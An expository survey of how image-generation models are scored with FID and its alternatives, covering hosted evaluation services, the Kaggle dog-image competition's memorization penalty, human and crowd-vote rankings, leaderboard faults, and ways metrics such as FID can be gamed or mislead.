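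A benchmark can also offer both local and cloud evaluation. SWE-bench, which tests how well AI systems fix real software problems, lets people score most of its test sets on their own computers or in the cloud, and recommends its own cloud tool. One test set, SWE-bench Multimodal, can be scored only with that tool.

The cost of hosting depends heavily on whether the service only scores images or also retrains models. Obukhov and colleagues computed all of torch-fidelity's metrics for 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 2 minutes and 26 seconds on one P100, a GPU from 2016. At that speed, a thousand submissions would take about 41 hours. Lucic and colleagues estimated that reproducing their study of GANs would take about 6.85 years on one P100, or 60,000 hours, because it involved training the models. An operator could reasonably score images for free, but would have to charge for retraining,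 find a sponsor for it or limit it to a few leading entries.

Somebody also has to maintain the service for years. The VIPriors challenges used one CodaLab site in 2020 and 2021 and another in 2022 and 2023. When a service closes or moves, its scores remain useful only if the operator has published the container, the reference statistics and the records somewhere else.

Running strangers' code is a security risk, so the operator has to isolate each submission and block its network access. The operator also has to remember that a high rank can lend credibility to a harmful model. Uploaded images carry far less risk, which is another reason the simplest design may be the easiest to start.

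A mistake in a central pipeline affects every entry. CodeSOTA's CIFAR-10 page labels FID "higher is better", although lower is better. If the site ranked models by that label, the worst generator would come first. Subtler mistakes are harder to notice when there is only one program, because there are no other scores to compare. When teams use different programs, disagreements between their scores can reveal an error, as happened with resizing. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing the code and running a second implementation on some of the entries. Central mistakes are also easier to repair than errors in numbers copied from paper to paper, because the operator can correct the program and rescore the stored images.

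Some companies won't upload their models. BatchBench had this problem with Claude Opus 5.5, which outsiders can use only through Anthropic's online interface. Topf and colleagues couldn't put it in a container, so they ran it themselves and released the code and the raw answers. The model identified 41 of the 46,150 images correctly, about chance level. To test it, they had to send the private test images to Anthropic's servers. By the rule that Sculley and colleagues propose, that test set has now leaked, although Anthropic received no labels.

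When an image generator is tested through a company's interface, the operator sends only class labels or prompts and gets images back, so the reference set can stay private. But the operator can't verify that the company is running the same model as last month, and the interface may not allow control of the random seed or the guidance. A service could list such entries separately and date each score.

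## What public evaluation services have fixed and what they have missed

In 2019 Kaggle came close to the strictest of these designs, in which the operator trains every entry itself. Its Generative Dog Images competition required programs that learn to generate images of dogs to train and run on Kaggle's machines. According to the organisers' paper, *On Training Sample Memorization*, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions. An earlier abstract, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), gives over 37,000, perhaps because it counts runs that never received a score.

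### The same photographs, hardware and time limit for everyone

Every program received the same 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs and had up to nine hours on one P100 GPU. It had to produce 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, which Kaggle scored. The programs ran in containers without internet access, so they couldn't download pretrained networks or extra photographs. Teams also couldn't spread training over several sessions, because a container couldn't load weights from an earlier session.

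These rules removed more variation than any scoring library can. All entries had the same training images, computing budget, number of generated images and scoring code, so a team with more hardware couldn't get a better FID by training for longer.

Scores still depended partly on luck and tuning. Teams could submit as often as they liked for two months and saw a public score each time. At the end, each team chose two submissions and was ranked by the better of the two private scores. A team could therefore train one program many times with different seeds and keep the luckiest runs. One entry in the top ten by private score used DCGAN, a GAN design from 2015, with a later method for stabilising training. This fits the finding by Lucic and colleagues that careful tuning can make up for a weaker design.

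### A second network and a penalty for copying

The organisers expected teams to overfit the public score, so they computed the private score differently. The public score used Inception and the training photographs, while the private score used NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, and a mix of ImageNet photographs, private dog photographs and dog pictures from the internet. Entrants didn't know which network or images the private score used.

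They also expected cheating. A program that returns the training photographs gets an excellent FID, so the organisers multiplied FID by a penalty for copying and called the result the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID):

$$\mathrm{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \mathrm{FID}, \qquad m_\tau = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

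Here $s$ is the average distance from the generated images to the closest training photographs:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \big|\cos\theta_{ij}\big|.$$

$N$ is the number of generated images, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the features of generated image $i$ and those of training photograph $j$. For each generated image, the program finds the training photograph whose features point in the most similar direction. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, so copying lowers $s$. If every image is an exact copy, $s$ is 0, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

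Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.2 and a submission has an FID of 40. If its average distance is 0.25, it gets no penalty and its MiFID is 40. At a distance of 0.19 its MiFID is 211, and at 0.05 it is 800. Because the penalty starts abruptly, two almost identical submissions on either side of the threshold could end up far apart in the ranking.

A badly placed threshold would therefore hurt honest teams. The organisers set it only after submissions closed, when they could see where the copied and honest entries lay. They took two weeks to rerun the scores, and teams could appeal against a penalty.

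They chose NASNet for the private score because it seemed to separate the two groups best. Their criterion was the sum of squared differences between the submissions' distances and the best threshold. The average distance minimises this sum, so the criterion equals the variance of the distances times the number of submissions. A network therefore scores higher the more widely it spreads the distances, even if the two groups overlap. In this case the groups did separate, with two distinct peaks and only a few entries on the wrong side.

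### What the review of the top 1,000 submissions found

The penalty didn't catch everything, so people who understood generative models read the code of the 1,000 highest-ranked submissions. MiFID had already pushed down enough cheats to cut this work about fivefold. The reviewers found four kinds of deliberate copying:

- Some programs cropped, blended or distorted the training photographs, or added noise to them. These were the easiest to spot.
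- Some trained a network to turn each of many fixed codes into one particular photograph.
- Some passed the photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and restores it. The slight loss of detail helped them avoid the penalty.
- "Memorization GANs" looked like ordinary GANs. The second network first saw only training photographs, so it learned to recognise them. The program then froze it and trained the generator against it, feeding in one fixed code per photograph.

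Memorization GANs were among the best-scoring entries, and participants argued at length about whether to allow them before the organisers banned them. The paper's later analysis covers 500 legitimate submissions, so the reviewers apparently rejected about half of the 1,000.

A closed environment removed differences in code and compute, but prize money introduced a new problem, the copying of training images. Copying improves the score on any FID service that uses the training images as its reference, and it took expert readers to detect it.

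Among the 500 legitimate submissions, models with a better FID also produced images closer to the training photographs. The correlation between FID and the distance $s$ was above 0.95 on both leaderboards. Some correlation is expected, because a better generator makes pictures more like real photographs, but it was also high among the top 100, whose images people could hardly tell apart in quality. The organisers conclude that unintentional memorisation is common. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of cheating, because FID and $s$ come from the same features, and the public FID used the training photographs as its reference.

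### Two private choices, two rankings

The public and private rankings broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the 1,675 submissions that teams selected for final scoring, but only one submission was in the top five under both FIDs. Among the 500 legitimate submissions, an entry's rank differed by an average of 94.7 places between the two. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 167 places on average, so the agreement was much looser than the correlation suggests.

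The organisers blame the choice of network and advise against trusting small gains in FID. Their experiment can't isolate the network, though, because the real images changed too. Teams had also picked their final entries after seeing the public scores, which probably widened the gap. Someone could separate these effects by scoring the same submissions with both networks against one set of real images. The organisers made this possible by releasing the 1,675 selected submissions, about 17 million images, along with the reviewers' labels.

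### Paying people to judge uploaded models

In the same year, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) at Stanford tried to standardise the human studies that had given Salimans and colleagues unstable results. *HYPE* set a standard task design, pay and selection process for workers, and offered the test as a service to which researchers could upload a model.

The cheaper of their two tests, HYPE∞, works like this:

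1. Draw 5,000 images from the model and 5,000 from its training set.
2. Recruit 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who have passed a qualifying test by classifying at least 65 percent of both real and fake images correctly.
3. Show each worker 50 real and 50 generated images, with no time limit, and pay 2 cents per correct answer.
4. Report the share of all answers that were wrong.

A score of 50 percent means workers did no better than chance. One evaluation took each worker about ten minutes and cost about 60 dollars in total.

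The other test, HYPE-time, measures how briefly a person can see an image and still judge it correctly. Each image appears for 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The program shortens the display after a run of correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes. The test took each worker an hour, cost about 360 dollars per model and ranked the generators in the same order. But it couldn't separate the two weakest models on CelebA, because workers recognized images from both as fake even at the shortest display time.

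The table gives HYPE∞ results for faces. "Truncated" means the generator draws its random inputs closer to their average, which makes the pictures more typical and less varied.

| Generator and dataset | Wrong answers | 95% interval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated, CelebA at 64 pixels | 50.7% | 48.2–53.1 | 131.7 |
| ProGAN, CelebA | 40.3% | 38.5–42.0 | 2.5 |
| BEGAN, CelebA | 10.0% | 7.2–13.3 | 67.7 |
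| WGAN-GP, CelebA | 3.8% | 3.2–5.7 | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, truncated, FFHQ at 1024 pixels | 27.6% | 22.9–32.4 | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, FFHQ | 19.0% | 15.5–22.4 | 4.4 |

Within each dataset, none of the intervals overlap, so the test separated all of these models. On CIFAR-10, however, it separated only StyleGAN from three older GANs, which scored between 13.2 and 14.8 percent.

Zhou and colleagues computed the intervals by repeatedly drawing 30 workers at random from the original group, with replacement, and recalculating the score. The intervals therefore cover differences between workers but not the variation from retraining the generator. They also can't show whether workers hired a year later, who have seen better fakes, would be equally hard to fool. Zhou and colleagues say the qualifying threshold may have to change with the GANs used in the test, and any such change would shift the scale.

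On FFHQ, truncation led more workers to mistake generated faces for real ones, but it worsened the FID by tripling it. A worker who sees 50 pictures can judge whether each looks real but will hardly notice that the generator produces too few kinds of face, whereas FID rises when variety is lost.

The paper's broader claim, that FID doesn't track human judgment at all, is less secure. The rank correlation over the six models is −0.029, where −1 would be ideal. It depends heavily on the FID of 131.7 for truncated StyleGAN on CelebA, which is hard to believe because the same images had a Kernel Inception Distance (KID) of only 0.005. Without that model the correlation is −0.8. The tables also give the four CelebA models the same KID and precision values as the same four designs on CIFAR-10, so at least one set must be a copying error. Five or six models are too few to settle whether FID tracks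 human judgment.

In December 2025, the project page for HYPE, by Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, still invited submissions through CodaLab Worksheets, a platform for running code. Submitted models had to be trained on CelebA or FFHQ. The page doesn't show whether anyone still pays workers to score them.

### Ranking generators by visitors' votes

Voting sites avoid paying raters by asking visitors to judge. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Waterloo site that opened in February 2024 and compared 35 open models for image generation, image editing and video generation. A visitor types a prompt, sees the outputs of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad".

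The site converts votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the predicted chance that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Jiang and colleagues instead fit all the ratings at once to the whole set of votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. They count each tie as half a win for each side.

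The operators moved all the models into common code and fixed the settings and prompt format for each, so no team could tune its guidance for a particular prompt or pick the best of many images. But the operators had to find good settings for other people's models, and a model they configured badly would rank too low.

Random variation remained large. By October 2024 the site had about 6,300 votes on image generation. Playground V2.5 led with a rating of 1122, ahead of FLUX.1-dev with 1114. Under the rating formula, an eight-point gap means the leader should win 51 percent of the time. The interval for FLUX.1-dev's rating ran from 1072 to 1159, so their order was uncertain.

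Jiang and colleagues also worry that uneven match-ups bias the ratings. Playground V2.5 was compared with the weak SDXL-Turbo 93 times and with most other models about 50 times. They point out that Playground V2.5 won only 58 percent of its comparisons with PixArt-σ. The ratings predict 64 percent, but with about 50 votes the standard error is 7 percentage points, so chance can explain the gap. The Bradley–Terry model also accounts for each opponent's strength, so uneven match-ups should matter mainly when a single rating can't describe an image generator, for instance one that draws people well and text badly.

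The team reviewed 303 of the votes for quality and judged 76 percent clearly reasonable, 17 percent debatable and 7 percent wrong. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. Before releasing its data, the team ran a safety filter that removed about 2,600 of 4,300 anonymous votes on image generation. Sexual content accounted for 86 percent of the removed votes, so about half of all 4,300 votes were on prompts flagged as sexual. If the public ranking included them, it partly measured which model handled such requests best. A fixed reference set avoids this problem because its operator chooses what to test.

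TIGER-Lab's *GenAI-Arena* was still running in October 2025, but according to its file list, its ranking files had last changed on 24 March 2025. Larger and faster voting sites have appeared since. Arena, a company with leaderboards for image generation and editing, reports over 82 million votes across all its categories. In *K-Sort Arena*, Li et al. let voters compare several outputs at once and found that the ratings settled 16.3 times faster than Elo ratings.

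### One language test, three sets of scores

Scores on hosted leaderboards for language models have also depended on the evaluation code, as they do for image generators. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard that scored submitted models on its own computers with one program, the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper.

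Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code. Three programs in common use gave the models slightly different prompts and, more importantly, read their answers differently. For each question:

- The original code compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest.
- Stanford's HELM code looks at the model's most probable next word out of its whole vocabulary. If that isn't the right letter, the answer is wrong.
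- The Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, text included.

The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the eight models in the test. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
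| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The Harness lowered the strong models' scores, raised the weak models' scores, and moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. These shifts are larger than most shifts between Inception networks. As with FID, no fixed factor could convert one program's scores into another's.

The leaderboard evaluated all its entries with the same code, but its scores were not comparable with published ones. The error, if it was one, was found only because the original code existed as an independent check. Volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

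The repair applied to only one leaderboard. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still reported that problems with MMLU evaluations made scores hard to compare. Stanford responded with another leaderboard, which uses standard prompts and lets readers inspect all the raw predictions.

Meanwhile, the leaderboard's tests became less useful. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached baseline human performance on MMLU and other tests, and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on test material. Version 2 replaced the tests in June 2024, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models on the leaderboard and now lists it among its archived projects.

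### An accepted range of scores

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, uses FID as a quality check, not to rank entries. Companies compete to run the same image generator as fast as possible, and some ways of speeding it up, such as calculating with fewer bits, can make the images worse. MLPerf therefore accepts a result only if its FID falls within a set range around the score of a reference implementation.

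Requiring FID to fall within a range suits the metric better than a leaderboard does. The range allows for small differences in hardware and rounding, and nobody gains by lowering FID further. A score well below the reference is also suspicious, since it suggests that the company changed the generator or the evaluation.

The check can only show that a fast version behaves like the reference. If the reference resizes images badly, every accepted result has the same fault. FID may also stay within the range after some changes that people would notice. And the method needs an agreed reference model, which researchers don't have when they introduce a new generator.

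### Faults that leaderboards share

Most public leaderboards don't run any evaluation themselves. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, examined 1,045 leaderboards for models with at least a billion parameters. On 644 of them, operators or contributors collected scores that someone else had computed. Such a leaderboard puts scores from different pipelines in one column without removing any of the variation between them.

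Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code and results, accounts for most of these. It hosted 566 of the leaderboards, and any registered user could add, change or delete scores there. For the other 479, models were usually run centrally.

Zhao and colleagues also reported faults to the operators and confirmed 476 cases. They sorted most of them into eight types, which include unclear, missing, outdated, duplicate and mismatched entries. Some are cosmetic, but others would mislead a reader:

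- One leaderboard presented scores as coming from models that had seen no worked examples, although the models had seen ten.
- One listed hundreds of scores of −1, which is impossible.
- One filed HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, under image classification.
- One showed different results on its website and on its GitHub page.

Operators or the researchers had fixed 207 of the 476 cases, or 43 percent. In 33 cases the operators deliberately left the fault in place. No operator disputed a report. The researchers reported problems as they came across them, so these counts don't measure how common the faults are. The counts also don't show how many rankings were wrong.

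Few leaderboard operators kept records that would let a reader trace a score. Only 367 of the leaderboards had a code repository, and 195 gave no link to a paper, code or website for the models they ranked. Outside Papers with Code, only nine had published more than one major release, so a reader could seldom tell which version of a pipeline had produced a score.

Services can also shut down, and closures have since affected more than half of the leaderboards in the study. Meta shut Papers with Code in July 2025, leaving only archived copies of its results tables, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it. CodaLab's competition service, which had hosted the VIPriors challenges, stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026. In *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*, Letournel (2026) told organisers who wanted to keep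 accepting entries to move their competitions to Codabench, CodaLab's successor.

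## Why a uniform score can still rank models wrongly

Standard code and shared services ensure that two people who score the same images get the same number, but they can't guarantee that the model with the better number makes better images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, scored against the training set. With the same pipeline, a generator called BAR-L scored 1.01. A leaderboard sorted by FID would place the generator above the photographs, although generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

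### Early evidence

Barratt and Sharma showed how badly the IS can mislead when someone optimises it directly, as Salimans and colleagues had warned. For each ImageNet class in turn, they started with random pixels and changed them in 100 small steps, each of which raised Inception's probability for that class. The resulting images looked like nonsense but had an IS of 986, close to the maximum of 1,000. Images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 reached 900 after similar changes, although they looked no more natural than before. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10.

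FID can fall a long way without any change to the images. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, the 2022 study that compared TensorFlow's and PyTorch's networks, demonstrated this with StyleGAN2 faces:

1. Generate 250,000 faces and compute their Inception features.
2. Give each face a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted mean and covariance are as close as possible to those of the real photographs.
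3. Draw 50,000 faces, using the weights as probabilities.

Selecting face images by weight lowered the FID from 5.30 to 1.78. On four other datasets, the same method cut it by 42 to 72 percent. The faces with the highest and lowest weights included realistic and flawed ones in roughly equal proportions, so the drop does not appear to come from leaving out bad images. With CLIP features, the distance for the faces fell by only 4 percent. The selection distorted KID as much as FID.

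The method works because Inception's features are closely tied to ImageNet's classes, which don't include "person" or "face". On portraits, the features respond to objects such as seat belts and bow ties, and a generator can match how often those appear without producing better faces. Even a simpler selection that matched only the number of images in each predicted class lowered FID by 8 to 11 percent.

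This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator builds on an ImageNet classifier. On faces, it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted images. Human raters and the CLIP distance both favoured StyleGAN2.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics and collected human judgments of realism. Commonly reported metrics such as FID did not reflect how realistic people found the diffusion models' images.

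### Generators that beat real photographs

Yang and colleagues looked for what FID misses by computing the Fréchet distance with other networks as well. Raw distances from different networks have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance for real validation photographs:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}.$$

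Here $\phi$ is the network that supplies the features. Validation photographs score exactly 1. $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ averages the ratio over six networks: Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer image network), MAE (trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on pictures with text).

| Images | FID | $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
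| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| Drift-L, pixel version | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 5.01 |

LightningDiT and Drift-L are tied on FID, but Drift-L's $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ is more than twice as high. PixNerd-XL has a clearly worse FID than Drift-L but a much better $\mathrm{FDr}^6$.

A generator can beat the validation photographs on FID because FID rewards closeness to the images the generator learned from. The disagreement between networks is stronger evidence that a uniform score can rank models wrongly. REPA-E's ratio is 0.70 with Inception, 2.44 with DINOv2 and 6.28 with CLIP.

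$\mathrm{FDr}^6$ averages over six networks, but they can contribute unevenly. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two thirds of the total for pMF-B, one of the weaker generators. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set, but the Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so the features are only about 1.4 times as far away. Distance in a network's features also doesn't have to match what people perceive.

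The paper also reports a human study, in which seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same class. Real photographs beat even the best generator in the study, which supports the claim that FID overstates progress. But the study compared only three generators with real images, too few to show that $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ ranks models as people would.

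### Training a generator to lower its FID

Researchers have long used FID to choose between models, which improves it indirectly. Training on it directly was impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step typically handles at most about a thousand. Yang and colleagues solved this with a method they call FD-loss, which fine-tunes an existing generator:

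1. Generate 1,024 images and compute their features.
2. Blend their statistics into a running average that represents many recent batches.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the running average and the stored statistics of the real images.
4. Adjust the generator to lower that distance, treating the contribution of earlier batches as fixed.

For pMF-B, which generates an image in one step, using only the current batch raised FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Using the running average instead lowered FID to 0.81 after 50 epochs.

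The next table shows results after 100 epochs. The "three networks" version was trained on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE together. The original JiT models run their network up to 200 times per image, while all the fine-tuned models run it once.

| Generator | FID, original | FID, Inception only | $\mathrm{FDr}^6$, original | $\mathrm{FDr}^6$, Inception only | $\mathrm{FDr}^6$, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
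| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

Training on Inception alone gave all four generators an FID far below that of real photographs. The pMF models also improved on $\mathrm{FDr}^6$, but the JiT models got worse on it. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate 100-fold, which gave pMF-B an IS of 660 and an FID of 2.09. The images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ rose to 50.66.

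Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call it "Fréchet hacking" when the distance a generator trains on keeps falling while image quality, or the distance in other networks' features, stalls or gets worse. Without changing pMF-B, they learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, which lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 even though the pattern was clearly visible. They also found that as JiT-B trained on Inception features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4 percent between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 percent.

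Training on more networks helps, but it makes $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ a less independent test, because the models in the last column of the table were trained against three of its six networks. On the other three, pMF-H averages 2.69, compared with 1.89 on all six, and JiT-B averages 8.45, compared with 5.53. Gao and colleagues therefore report the average over the three held-out networks separately, as FD-r3.

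Their remedy adds a network that keeps changing during training to expose remaining differences between real and generated images. The method rescales this network's features, because the network could otherwise increase the distance by making its outputs larger. JiT-B's held-out average fell from 8.45 to 6.03, still six times the value for real photographs.

If a shared service publishes its scoring network, teams can also train their models against it. Keeping a second scoring network secret, as the organisers of the Kaggle dog competition did, would make this harder.

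### Why FID can rise while the images improve

FID can move in the wrong direction even when no one is trying to game it. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences. They computed FID against six sets of real or reference images.

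As ImageReward improved, FID fell with two sets of face photographs but rose with COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (a set of captioned photographs). The result with the sixth set, MJHQ-30K, was in between.

Lee and Pak link this to how spread out the reference images are in feature space. FID follows precision (realism) for face photographs, which are similar to one another, and recall (variety) for sets like COCO, which cover many kinds of scene. If extra steps make each picture better but the batch less varied, FID can rise.

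Their density measure statistically explains 71 percent of the differences between datasets in how FID responds to the number of steps. With only six datasets, this figure depends largely on the contrast between the face datasets and the rest. Density doesn't order the four non-face datasets well, since MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO but has a more favourable trend. The pattern also appeared with KID and with DINOv2 features, so replacing the formula or the network would not remove it.

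Lee and Kim found that two thirds of the rise on COCO came from the direction in feature space that runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. At 15 steps, the average generated image was 0.58 standard deviations closer to the simple end than the average COCO image, and at 50 steps it was 0.69 closer. The Fréchet formula squares the shift, so if the spread stays the same, this direction's contribution grows by about 40 percent.

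FID correctly shows that the images moved away from COCO, but treating that distance as a measure of quality is a mistake. Researchers working on faster image generation can make the same mistake, since they often use an unchanged or lower FID as evidence that quality hasn't dropped. On COCO, a method that makes each picture worse could pass that test.

Both studies use an old generator and rely on ImageReward, another automatic score with its own flaws. They show that FID and ImageReward disagree. Other researchers have reported sharper images at higher FIDs, which suggests that FID is often wrong when the two disagree.

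### Replacements and the choices they bring

Some proposed replacements change the network, some change the distance formula and some change both.

| Metric | What it changes | New choices to fix |
|---|---|---|
| FD-DINOv2 | DINOv2 features in the Fréchet formula | size and version of DINOv2, which of its outputs to use, resizing |
| CMMD | CLIP features and a kernel distance related to KID | version of CLIP, width of the kernel, resizing |
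| $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ | average of six Fréchet ratios | the six networks and their settings, the validation images |
| MIND | a distance computed by sorting | number of directions, scale factor, number of images, scoring network |

FD-DINOv2 follows the advice of Stein and colleagues, who found that a large version of DINOv2 allowed a much richer evaluation. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) objects that DINOv2 and CLIP share Inception's basic fault, which is that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore changes in texture and sharpness that people notice. That may limit both networks, but the FastGAN comparison shows that CLIP features can still reveal errors that Inception features miss.

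The CLIP and MAE networks in $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so ImageNet samples of 256 by 256 pixels must be downsized, which can again cause aliasing.

CMMD, which Jayasumana proposed in *Rethinking FID*, measures the similarity of two images as $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma)$, where $x$ and $y$ are their features. A small $\sigma$ makes only near-identical images count as similar, and a large one makes almost all images count as similar, so two teams using different values of $\sigma$ would get different scores.

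$\mathrm{FDr}^6$ needs a fixed number of images because dividing by the validation photographs' score doesn't cancel finite-sample bias. With DINOv2, that score is 14.19. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of about 7 points for generated images at that sample size. If the bias is similar for photographs, it makes up about half of the denominator, and a different number of images would change the ratio considerably.

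Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, propose the Monge Inception Distance, which replaces the Fréchet formula but normally keeps Inception's features. The program

1. picks a random direction in feature space and computes each image's position along it,
2. sorts the positions of the real images and those of the generated images,
3. pairs the two lists in order and averages the squared gaps, and
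4. repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions, averages the results and multiplies by three times the number of features.

Comparing sorted feature values reveals differences that means and covariances miss. Suppose eight real images have the values −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 on one feature, and eight generated images have −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so their FID is zero. But the values at each position in the sorted lists differ by 1, so the average squared gap is 1.

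Berthet and colleagues tested this by attacking the metrics. They took 4,096 copies of one image and altered each imperceptibly so that the mean and covariance of their features approached those of real images. The pictures were still nearly identical, but FID fell to 11 percent of its starting value, a kernel distance like CMMD's to 12 percent, and MIND, which was more resistant to the attack, to 31 percent.

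On 64-pixel ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated real from generated images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. The kernel distance was about as good as MIND at ranking snapshots of a model, but slower to compute. These tests included no human ratings. Any flaws in the features MIND uses also affect its scores.

The scale factor makes MIND's values resemble FID-50K, which could lead people to put both in one table column. Two finite sets of real photographs have a MIND above zero, so scores from different numbers of images aren't comparable. Berthet and colleagues publish short reference code, which should limit differences between implementations if others copy it and its settings.

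### What FID is still good for

Critics of FID still report it. Yang and colleagues list it with IS so that readers can compare their models with earlier work, because a new metric lacks a decade of published scores. To obtain $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ for older generators, they had to produce 50,000 new images from each one. This introduced further differences. LightningDiT scored 1.42 in their pipeline, while Zhou, Li and colleagues list 1.28 for it with balanced labels. Lee and Kim add that a single number makes models easy to compare, which encourages competition.

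FID is also useful for detecting large differences and for comparisons within one project. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* concludes that high values indicate failed training quite reliably and that FID is dependable for following a training run. According to people who had collectively trained over 10,000 generative models, when adjusting a model's settings improves FID, the images generally improve too. FID is less reliable for comparing models with different designs or training methods.

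FID is most dependable when the difference in quality is large, as it is between two ways of sampling from JiT-L. The model scores 2.59 with its usual 50 steps and 291.59 when it generates in a single step without further training. $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ gives the same ranking, with 10.73 against 214.75, and the single-step images are unrecognisable. But even a large FID gap can mislead if one of the models was trained on the features that FID uses, as the fine-tuned JiT-B was, or on those of a similar classifier. Such a model also needs a score from a network that played no part in its training, and preferably human ratings.
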